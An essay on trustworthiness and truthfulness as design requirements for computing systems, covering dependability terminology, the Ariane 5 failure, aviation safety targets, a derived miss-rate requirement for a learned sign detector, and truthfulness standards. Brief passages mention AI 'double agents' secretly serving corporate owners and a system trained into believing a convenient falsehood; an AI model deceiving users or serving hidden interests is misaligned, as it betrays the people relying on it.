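# Trustworthiness and truthfulness as design requirements for computing systems in consequential settings

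## What trustworthiness and truthfulness mean for a computing system

A computing system is trustworthy when it deserves to be relied on for a stated purpose and there is evidence that it does. It is truthful when it asserts nothing false. Both properties matter most in consequential settings, where a wrong output can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. These settings include autopilots and bookkeeping. The British Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers based on figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system. Engineers have worked on trustworthiness for decades, mostly under the name of dependability. Truthfulness had little place in that work, but it became harder to ignore once computers began to answer questions in prose.

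Peter G. Neumann discussed trustworthiness and truthfulness together in a June 2017 Communications of the ACM column, *Trustworthiness and Truthfulness Are Essential*. Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, founded the RISKS Forum, an online digest of computer failures, in 1985. He died in May 2026 (*Peter G. Neumann, who warned of computer security risks, dies at 93*, The Star, 2026).

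Neumann wrote that trustworthiness "should be a basic requirement of all computer-related systems", above all in mission-critical uses. Whole industries and nations depend on enterprises that run on computers, and people who trust an untrustworthy system tend to find out too late. He also wanted readers to consider the total system, including the people who design and operate it, because their assumptions often cause problems. In his example, a vehicle judges how slippery the road is by checking whether the windscreen wipers are on, so its advice may be wrong even when every part works perfectly.

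Neumann therefore asked for measures of assurance and warned that evaluators usually assess a system only against the threats they have thought of. He complained that people were trusting systems without the strong safety arguments that regulated industries such as aviation demand. Such an argument is now called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

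Neumann treated honesty differently. To be honest is to assert only what one believes, so a witness who sincerely misremembers is honest but untruthful. Neumann thought people would not generally ask whether a computer is honest, because it has no moral compass. Truthfulness, he wrote, "is another matter", and it can indeed be checked by comparing an output with the facts, without first deciding what, if anything, the machine believes. But he then allowed that people might call a system "dishonest or even untruthful" if it gave wrong answers in certain cases, especially if someone had programmed it to, and he mentioned proprietary voting machines. The most natural reading is that the dishonesty of a rigged voting machine belongs to whoever rigged it. Neumann later traced such faults to the people who commission, design, program or use computers.

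### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the reliance that people actually place in something, and it can be much greater or less than its trustworthiness warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong, and on those the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. These results show severe over-reliance on advice that the radiologists believed was algorithmic. Because the researchers had made up the suggestions, the results do not show how often such errors occur in a clinic.

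Under-reliance attracts less attention. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an assistant that answered dermatology questions and cited its sources. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and the assistant's was right. The physicians took the assistant's advice in 110 of these decisions and did not take it in 61. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and it would have risen further if they had taken the advice in more of those 61 decisions.

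Physicians were more likely to change their minds when they thought a citation supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was right, those who saw support adopted its advice 76.9% of the time, against 34% for those who saw none. When the assistant was wrong and the physician right, physicians who saw support kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, against 23 of 25 where they saw none. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the impressions at random, but the results fit a wider pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when the correction took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably. Neither factor has anything to do with how good the system is. An engineer who simply tried to raise users' trust would help with the 61 missed corrections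 but make the mammogram problem worse.

### The vocabulary of dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of most of the terms that engineers use here. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that one can justifiably trust. Since every real system fails sometimes, it adds that a dependable system avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Where failure means harm, someone has to quantify "acceptable" by setting a safety target, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful failure per hour, mile or use.

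Dependability combines several attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity means that nothing improperly alters the system, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and note that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative.

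They also distinguish between failure, error and fault, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the launcher's attitude and movement. Engineers had carried this software over from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. The fault was an instruction that converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, with no protection against a larger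 value. It did no damage on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different early trajectory with a much higher horizontal velocity, so the number grew too large and the processor raised an exception, which was the error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, so it did, and the unit failed.

A backup unit ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. This is a textbook common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards are lost for one shared reason. The failure of a component also acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. Here, the failed primary unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the launcher veered, began to break up and destroyed itself about 39 seconds after the start of the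 flight sequence. The code that caused the failure served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running because it had allowed Ariane 4 crews to restart a late countdown quickly, which they did only once, in 1989.

### Meeting the specification and still failing

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough for someone to check a system against it. Verification is checking, by test or by proof, that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification captures what the system needs to do in practice. The supplier of the Ariane unit had done what its contract asked, but the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so verification could not reveal the problem. Nobody tested the unit on the ground against the new trajectory, although the Board judged that a test with simulated sensor signals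 would have exposed the problem. In present-day terms, the unit had left its operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Nobody had stated that range for the Ariane unit, and the Board recommended that every mission-critical device carry such a declaration.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has read hundreds of accident reports over 40 years, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. She says she has never seen one in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She therefore insists that reliability and safety are different properties. A gun that fires reliably harms nobody in an empty desert but is dangerous in a crowded shopping mall. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while it poisons the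 surrounding land. In slides for a USENIX conference, she adds the example of the battery fires on the Boeing 787, where the software met all its requirements and shut down various electronics, including the ventilation that would have carried smoke out of the cabin.

Systems that are safe but often unavailable are also common. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks trades availability for safety, so it may hold up trains every week but never cause a collision. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and they point out that availability and safety can conflict.

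The taxonomy's list of attributes omits truthfulness, but it can classify an untruthful answer as a failure. A content failure occurs when the information a system delivers departs from what its function requires, and the failure is unsignalled if no warning comes with it. A false answer in confident prose is an unsignalled content failure. One defence, similar to the red signal, is abstention, in which the system declines to answer when its confidence is too low. A system that declined every question would never assert a falsehood, but it would be useless. To abstain usefully, a system must be reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that prove true. A truthfulness requirement must also specify whose account of the facts counts.

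### Behaviour that no programmer wrote

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out, such as a language model or a camera program that picks out pedestrians. When one fails, investigators cannot trace the failure to individual programming decisions as they can with conventional software. After the Ariane accident, they could read the code and find that an earlier analysis had identified seven variables at risk of the same overflow, that programmers had protected four of them, and that the reasoning for leaving the horizontal one unprotected was mistaken. A learned component consists largely of numerical parameters, none of which represents a decision that anybody made. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, remarks that machine-learning systems lack source code in the conventional sense (Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*).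 Neumann had already complained that many learning systems cannot specify how they reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether the decision was valid.

When a component is learned from examples, a fault may lie in the training data, as Neumann also noted. Engineers usually repair it with more training, which can disrupt behaviour that was fine before. The specification also changes, because no one can write a complete rule, in terms of pixels, for what counts as a pedestrian. If someone could, there would be little need to learn it from examples. Engineers can still specify how often the component may miss a pedestrian, and in what light and weather. This is a requirement on the component's results, so they check it by sampling those results across the operating domain, under conditions that resemble what the component will meet. Distribution shift occurs when the data in use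 differ from the data used to build or test the component. The Ariane software had a very similar problem, although it involved no learning.

The contrast between conventional software and learned components is easy to overstate, because conventional software could never be checked exhaustively either. Leveson cites an estimate of 10<sup>40</sup> possible states for one aircraft collision-avoidance system. Her main complaint, that people ask software to do the wrong thing, applies equally to a component that learned to do it.

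### Whether these properties are essential

Neumann had not softened his position by 2018, when he called computer systems "still inherently untrustworthy" in a Communications of the ACM interview, *Promoting Common Sense, Reality, Dependable Engineering*. He said that the needs he had listed in a book 24 years earlier still existed.

Avižienis and colleagues write that no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure, so one should treat each attribute as relative and probabilistic, and accept that some must give way to others. They class an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault in itself. Their example is the AAS, which was meant to replace the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States. Its original contract allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 raised this a hundredfold, to five minutes. The project still collapsed, at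 a cost of $1.5 billion, which they blame partly on organisational incompetence.

The two views are closer than Neumann's title suggests. He too wrote that nobody should expect perfection of computers, or of people. He did insist on evidence, but nothing in the taxonomy opposes that. The views differ on whether there is a level of trustworthiness below which no benefit justifies use. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as great as the benefit of the service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater or not comparable at all. Weighing harm against benefit works well enough for minor failures. For catastrophic ones, the two may have no common unit, and the people who benefit may not be those who are harmed.

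Making trade-offs also requires measurement, and Leveson doubts that anyone can measure safety this way. She writes that virtually every accident she has studied involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. However, a sample of accidents cannot show how many such assessments were right. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that their field had no consensus on measures of dependability.

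Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine is the kind of thing that anyone can trust. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports a split between those who equate trust with reliance and those who regard trust in artefacts as a category mistake. Ryan (2020) defends the second position in *In AI We Trust*, arguing against a European Commission expert group whose call for "trustworthy AI" covered the technology itself.

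On Ryan's analysis, if I trust you to do something, I am confident that you will do it, I believe you are competent, I am vulnerable to what you do, and I may feel betrayed if you let me down. I also expect you to act from a suitable motive. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. It cannot meet the condition of motive, because it feels no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility for a commitment, and so it cannot betray anyone. Someone whose lift breaks down is disappointed rather than betrayed. AI does satisfy a "rational" account of trust, which ignores motive and requires only a sound prediction, but Ryan holds that this account describes mere reliance. He borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his conduct but would be unwise to trust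 him. Ryan concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the individuals in them, partly because a manufacturer might otherwise blame a crash on the vehicle's own decision.

The worry about responsibility is a good one, but the employer example is weaker than it looks. He is risky to rely on because his good conduct depends on the sanctions and may end when they do. An engineer would call that a narrow operating domain that should be documented. The same question about limits applies to braking software, which has no ill will to conceal. The proposed replacement word, "reliable", also has a problem. In engineering it already means continuity of correct service, which Leveson's chemical plant can provide while being unsafe.

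Schneier's 2025 article amounts to a reply to Ryan, though it does not discuss him. Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which is about "reliability and predictability" and lets strangers deal with one another. You can rely on interpersonal trust when a friend carries a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery service needs social trust, backed by laws and security technologies. He and Ryan agree that treating an AI as a friend is a category error, and that the law should bind the people and companies who control AI, since AI has no agency of its own. But Schneier keeps the word "trustworthy" and argues that it can describe an AI service if governments impose transparency, security standards and penalties large enough to matter.

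Schneier's account also has a gap. He wants AI that works in the user's interest, and he fears "double agents" that secretly serve their corporate owners, but predictability doesn't rule these out. A chatbot that always recommends the airline that pays its owner a commission is predictable. To explain what is wrong with it, Schneier needs something closer to the view that *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) attributes to Russell Hardin, that trusting someone includes believing they have taken your interests into their own. Ryan would ask Schneier whether a machine could meet that condition, or only the company behind it.

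Simion and Kelp (2023) try to extend trustworthiness to machines in another way. They define it as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that an artefact's functions give it norms to fulfil. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) rejects this, arguing that a tool does not have commitments in the relevant sense. It also ties honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, so that the word "honest" applies only to systems that people treat as proper objects of trust, as Askell and colleagues propose for Anthropic's model Claude. If that is correct, Neumann's remark that nobody would ask whether a computer is honest holds for some systems but not others, depending on how the argument about trust is resolved. His demand for truthfulness does not depend on that argument, because a wrong drug dose on a screen is false either way.

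## Turning a safety target into requirements for a learned component

Neumann's demand for evidence can be met only if somebody has written down what the evidence must show. By the mid-1980s, engineers who built secure computers had done this by writing rules that a system must never break, while those who certified aircraft had set limits on how often a failure may happen, given how much harm it does. Anyone who specifies a learned component today borrows from both methods, but mostly from aircraft certification.

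### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense (1985) issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, so that its agencies could judge how far to trust a computer with classified information. Four of its six fundamental requirements describe what the system must do: enforce an explicit security policy, label every file or other object with its sensitivity, identify every user, and keep a protected record of actions that affect security. The other two concern evidence that the system does these things. Outsiders must be able to evaluate the mechanisms responsible, and those mechanisms must have continuous protection against tampering.

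The central rule compares the user's label with the file's. A user may read a file only if the user's security level is at least as high as the file's and the user's categories include all of the file's. A user may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the user's and the file's categories include all of the user's, which stops anyone from copying secrets into a less protected place. Because the computer already holds both labels, engineers can state the rule in logic, and nobody has to debate whether a particular access broke it.

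Products could earn one of seven ratings, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the lower classes, assurance came mostly from testing. For A1, developers had to write a formal model of the security policy and prove it consistent with its axioms. They then wrote a formal specification of the trusted part of the system, used formal and informal arguments to show that it agreed with the model, and mapped it to the source code, by hand if necessary. A1 also required that testing reveal no design flaws and at most a few correctable implementation flaws. Even for A1, proof extended only to the design. The Department expected later systems to extend it to the source code, but described most such improvements as "beyond current technology".

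The criteria dealt mainly with the disclosure of data, so a computer could earn an A1 rating, the highest, and still calculate incorrectly. The rating also applied to the product, not to any particular use of it, and an official still had to approve each system for its own setting. Both limits fit the idea that a system is trustworthy for a stated purpose. The method is harder to apply to a learned component. It needs a rule that someone can write in logic and a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, and a neural network that detects road signs has neither.

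### How much harm, how often

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft failures by their worst effects and sets a maximum average probability for each class. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular for manufacturers, gives the current scale for large aircraft.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
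| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10<sup>-3</sup> or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10<sup>-5</sup> or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10<sup>-7</sup> or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10<sup>-9</sup> or less |

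The last figure, one in a billion, comes from rough budgeting for Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That left 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour for all systems. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the regulator assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than 100 ways and gave each an equal share. The FAA has kept these values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service.

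The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and only rarely makes an exception because a failure is unlikely. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent of one another. For minor failures, the FAA does not require manufacturers to demonstrate the probability by calculation.

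### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Engineers traditionally divide these targets only among an aircraft's hardware. They assign software a level of process rigour instead, based on the severity of the failures it could cause. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for developers at each level: 71 at Level A, the strictest, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*). The FAA relies on process rigour because a complex system has too many possible states to test them all, so developers have to catch errors as they write the requirements, design and code. According to the standard, meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

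Researchers disagree about whether software can have a failure rate. A bug causes a failure every time the same circumstances recur, so in that sense it is not random. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, replies that the circumstances arise at random, so there is a probability of meeting the ones that trigger the bug. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run. They describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February, so if it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail the following day.

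These are good arguments against inferring a failure rate from a clean record, but weaker arguments that no rate exists. The leap-day bug has a definite frequency of one day in 1,461, although nobody watching the program in 2019 could have estimated it.

Rushby and his co-authors offer a way to connect process rigour with probability. Let *p* be the probability that the software contains no relevant fault, and *q* the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does contain one. The probability of surviving *n* flights without a software failure is then

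*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first does not change. If all the work at Level A justifies a *p* of 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the aircraft type will complete its entire service life without such a failure, even over a billion flights. There might be only about a thousand test flights before certification, so testing alone could not support that conclusion. Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators in effect accept evidence that is sufficient for the first six months with a small fleet, then use that experience to justify the next six. They offer the theory as an explanation of existing practice and propose experiments to test it.

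The formula also shows why a learned component needs different treatment. Nobody expects an image classifier to be free of faults, because it will give the wrong answer on some images. With *p* at zero, only the term that shrinks is left, and how fast it shrinks depends on *q*. A component that fails on 2 approaches in 10,000 has only about a 14% chance of getting through 10,000 approaches without a failure. A rigorous development process improves that chance only if it lowers *q*, so somebody has to set a limit on *q* and measure it. Rigour still matters because developers can mislabel data or write faulty code around the model.

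The draft aviation standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), as presented in August 2025, sets both objectives for the development process and performance thresholds. It covers only models that learned from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. It stops at Level C, which excludes any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The presenters described a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which is hard to reconcile with performance thresholds. A detector that is allowed to miss one image in ten can qualify, so "correct" must mean that the model meets its requirements, not that its answers are always right.

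A first ballot on the standard produced about 1,800 comments, and publication was delayed from June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems (2026)*, the final report of a three-year project, also recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

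### From a safety target to a miss rate

The most complete published derivation of such a threshold is in Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). Pai adapts an aircraft emergency braking system that Dmitriev and colleagues had analysed the year before, keeping the crew alert but leaving out the automatic braking. A forward-facing camera films the ground while the aircraft taxis, and a neural network checks the footage for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. If it detects one, the system alerts the crew.

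The crew is supposed to see the signs without the alert, which helps only if they are distracted. The earlier analysis therefore classed a failed alert as minor, which permits one failure in 1,000 flight hours. In a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures, missed signs had a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Halving this, mainly to allow for an average of two signs per flight, leaves 2 in 10,000. Pai states the result as a limit per taxi operation, although the halving makes more sense for a limit per sign.

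The next step is to work out how many images the network can examine before the alert must be given. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the sign comes into range at 85 metres. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking begins and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. In that time the network examines 12 images, and a simple rule confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The alert therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images.

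If each image has the same miss rate *m*, and the images fail independently, the probability of a missed sign is the binomial sum

P(missed sign) = Σ<sub>*i* = 7 to 12</sub> C(12, *i*) × *m*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *m*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are misses. With *m* at 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1<sup>7</sup> × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The term for 8 misses adds another 0.3 in 100,000, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total of 5 in 100,000 is a quarter of what the target allows. Raising *m* to about 0.124 brings the total to the target. Pai therefore requires the network's true miss rate to be at most 0.124 and the rate measured in testing to be at most 0.1.

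Whether the system meets the target depends on the confirmation rule as well as the network. The network could miss about 17.7% of images and still meet the target if the rule required 5 detections, but only 8.7% if it required 7. Dmitriev and colleagues used a different approximation for the same system and chose 5 detections with a miss rate of up to 0.19. On the binomial sum, that gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target. The limit also depends on where engineers draw the component's boundary. It is 2 in 10,000 for the network and the confirmation rule together, and 0.1 for the network alone.

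The test set has to be large enough to tell 0.1 from 0.124. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to stray from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data. For a tolerance ε and a probability δ of straying further than that, the number of independent samples must be at least

ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε<sup>2</sup>

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between the two miss rates, and δ at 0.001. The logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.601, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012<sup>2</sup> = 0.000288 gives 26,393 samples, rounded up. A network that misses exactly 10% of these samples then very probably has a true miss rate below 11.2%, well under 12.4%. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it assumes so little. A normal approximation would reduce the number to about 6,800.

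The requirements need more work in two places. Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. If this limit applies to every approach, a network that exactly meets the other requirements would exceed it on one approach in nine. More seriously, the requirements cover only missed signs. A network that reported a No Entry sign in every image would satisfy them all, and the crew would soon ignore it. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without limits on false detections, and leaves these limits to future work.

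### When the images fail together

The binomial sum is correct only if errors on the 12 images are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin. But the images show the same sign through the same lens in the same light, and are taken within about 1.2 seconds. If low sun or peeling paint spoils the first image, it will probably spoil most of the others.

If the images always fail together, the miss rate for signs is the same as the miss rate for images, 0.1, which is 500 times the target. The worst case is that misses always come in groups of exactly 7, the smallest number that defeats the alert. An average of 1.2 misses per approach would then lose 17% of signs. To guarantee the target without any assumption about how misses cluster, the miss rate per image would have to be no more than about 0.00012, which is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124.

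Real images presumably fall somewhere in between, but even slight clustering of misses can eliminate the safety margin. If a network's misses are independent except on one approach in 6,700, where glare makes it miss every image, those approaches alone use up the whole margin between 5 in 100,000 and 2 in 10,000. Yet they raise the miss rate per image only from 0.1000 to 0.1001, a difference that no test with a tolerance of 0.012 could detect.

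The independence assumption also makes demanding targets look far too easy. By the same calculation, a network that misses 4% of images would miss only about one sign in 10 million, a rate in the "hazardous" row of the FAA's table. That rate is implausible for a system that just looks at the same sign 12 times in quick succession. Under the FAA's definition, a run of misses with one shared cause is a single failure, so engineers should give repeated looks little of the credit they normally give redundancy. The two Ariane reference units were also redundant, but both failed from the same cause.

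Pai concedes that "the IID constraint is not met" (IID means independent and identically distributed) but defends the method in two ways. First, the requirements meet the target by construction, because Pai derived them from it mathematically, and random behaviour lies between the best possible component, which is always right, and the worst, which is always wrong. Second, the method uses the IID assumption only to define the requirements, and engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated data.

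The argument from construction fails because the construction includes the assumption. Random behaviour lies between the two extremes, but so does the behaviour of a network that misses every image on one approach in ten. That network exactly meets the requirement on individual images but falls short of the safety target by a factor of 500.

The argument about verification is much better, because Pai's list of requirements begins with the target of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. A team that checked this on whole approaches would catch the bad network. But then the requirement on whole approaches is the one that protects people, and the 0.1 is a design aim for those who train the network. This check also requires more testing. Showing directly that the target is met, with 95% confidence, takes about 15,000 independent approaches with no missed signs. If the 26,393 samples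 come 12 to an approach, they represent only about 2,200 approaches, which is too few.

### Writing down the operating domain

A miss rate means little unless the specification also states where it applies. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the combined frequency of all possible inputs that the model gets wrong. The operating domain therefore has to include both the conditions and how often each one occurs.

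An average miss rate can hide poor performance in some conditions. In an invented example, a network misses 5% of images in clear weather and 50% in heavy rain, and it rains heavily on a tenth of approaches. Its overall miss rate is 9.5%, so it meets the image requirement. But in heavy rain the alert fails on 39% of approaches, even if misses are independent from one image to the next. Overall, the aircraft misses nearly 4% of signs, about 190 times the target. At an airport with twice as much heavy rain, the average miss rate rises to 14%, and the network also fails the image requirement.

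One remedy is to apply the miss rate separately to each condition. Engineers then have to decide how finely to divide the conditions, and there is no natural place to stop. Rain and darkness are obvious conditions to include, but engineers are unlikely to list a parked fuel truck that half hides a sign every evening.

For safety purposes, Pai would treat most of a model's failures on unusual or slightly disturbed inputs as evidence that someone described the operating domain badly. Aviation already takes this view of conventional software that cannot cope with abnormal inputs, whereas machine-learning researchers generally treat such failures as a lack of robustness, separate from ordinary errors. Pai's position agrees with Leveson's view that accidents come from bad requirements. It also places a heavy burden on whoever describes the domain, who has to foresee the limiting and abnormal cases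 along with the normal ones.

The rest of the system must ensure that the network receives only inputs from the domain its designers intended, because the network will produce an answer even for inputs outside that domain. The specification should also state how long its assumptions are likely to hold, because the miss rate changes when the mix of inputs changes.

Classifying a failed alert as minor also assumes that an attentive pilot is the main safeguard. If pilots come to rely on the alert, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment relied on suggested ratings, a missed sign becomes more dangerous even though the network has not changed. The fault tree is unlikely to show this increased danger because the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

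### What resists specification

A No Entry sign is about the easiest object for a camera to find, because airports use a standard design and want people to notice it. Even so, Pai cannot write out what the network should do. The network behaves correctly if it agrees, on every image, with a "true" function from images to answers, but Pai notes that this function is usually unknown. In practice, people label many images and use the labels in its place.

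Careful annotators could disagree about whom to label as a pedestrian, for example someone pushing a bicycle, a child on a parent's shoulders or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van. Defining a pedestrian by purpose, as anyone the vehicle must not hit, would be better for safety, but that definition is no easier to compute from pixels.

Sepsis is harder still, because nobody can see it the way they can see a person. Doctors define it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to infection, and no instrument measures whether a response is abnormal. A developer who needs thousands of labelled patients might instead label them using billing codes or the time a doctor ordered antibiotics. A model that predicts the antibiotic order could score very well but be of little use, because the doctor already suspects an infection by then. Patients whose sepsis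 everyone missed would count as healthy in the test data.

Neumann's wiper example has the same structure, using the wipers as a stand-in for wetness and wetness as a stand-in for slipperiness. Each substitution seems reasonable, but the result is wrong on a clear night with black ice and when a driver is washing dust off the windscreen. In his Communications of the ACM column, Neumann adds that at least one airline accident resulted from a similarly indirect judgement of how slippery a runway was. Verification could not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was in choosing what to measure. A specification that relies on a stand-in should therefore name it and give evidence that it tracks the real quantity, so that someone can check the link separately.

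Some engineers limit the size of the error instead of defining the object. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety (2026)* considers a car that uses cameras to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The learned models that estimate the car's lane position and following distance come with no specification of their errors, which can grow in rain and fog. The paper starts with a controller that would keep the car safe if perception were perfect, then examines whether correcting the output of a flawed perception module can keep the car safe. It uses a "perception contract", which bounds the module's errors. Researchers have already used such contracts to verify a lane-keeping system, automated drone landing and formation flight.

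Such a contract is a real specification, and it connects directly to harm, because an error in distance matters only if it could lead to a collision. It also avoids Pai's difficulty with averages if the bound holds throughout the stated conditions. Someone still has to show that it does, and for a learned module that evidence comes from samples. The approach also works best for physical quantities. Engineers can check an estimate of the distance to a car against a second instrument's measurement, but they have no comparable instrument for sepsis.

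Many properties that people want from AI have neither an agreed definition nor a physical measurement. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes a method for turning concerns such as fairness and transparency into written requirements. The method would combine a checklist of 60 concerns, which prompts questions from the people affected by a system, with templates that record the answers and who is responsible for them. The paper presents the method as a vision and illustrates it with software that screens job applications, but the researchers have yet to validate it.

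The method would probably help a team notice concerns it might otherwise miss, which is useful because the fault often lies in a missing requirement. But the sample entries still need much work. One requires compliance with the EU's AI Act, which only points the team to another document. Another requires performance when inputs are disturbed, but doesn't specify the kind or size of disturbance or a minimum performance, so a tester could not say whether a system had passed. The most checkable entry that Villamizar and colleagues give is that each decision "must be accompanied by a plain-language explanation". A tester can confirm that an explanation is there, but a fluent and false account of why an applicant was rejected would also pass.

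## Writing truthfulness as a requirement

A tester can fail a fluent but false explanation of why an applicant was rejected only if the system is required to give true explanations. Whoever writes that requirement has to decide which statements it covers, what those statements must match to count as true, how often the system may be wrong, and how often it may decline to answer.

### True to what

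Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, and one record lists a patient who is allergic to penicillin as having no allergies. A summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the record but false, while one that mentions the allergy is true but unsupported by the record. Whether either summary is honest depends on what the model believes, if it believes anything.

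Faithfulness to a source is the easiest of these to check, because the tester can compare the output with the source. It suits summaries, translations and answers drawn from a fixed set of documents. But it doesn't protect against errors in the source. An assistant that faithfully read out the Post Office's Horizon figures would have reported shortfalls that did not exist.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) prefer truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because there is no agreed way to find out what a model believes. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a system too opaque to examine. Honesty is also hard to assess in a product with many interacting parts. Similarly, if a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false, the company has arguably lied even though she has not. If training rewards both honesty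 and a convenient falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

They would still test for honesty where they can. Testers see only a sample of a system's statements, so evidence that its statements always match its beliefs would give some reassurance about the ones they don't see.

### Which statements count

Evans and colleagues would let a system tell stories that contain false sentences if it first makes clear that the stories are fiction. They might also allow a few supervised exceptions, such as undercover police work under a court order. For ambiguous statements, they would score each reading separately and weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height but not of volume.

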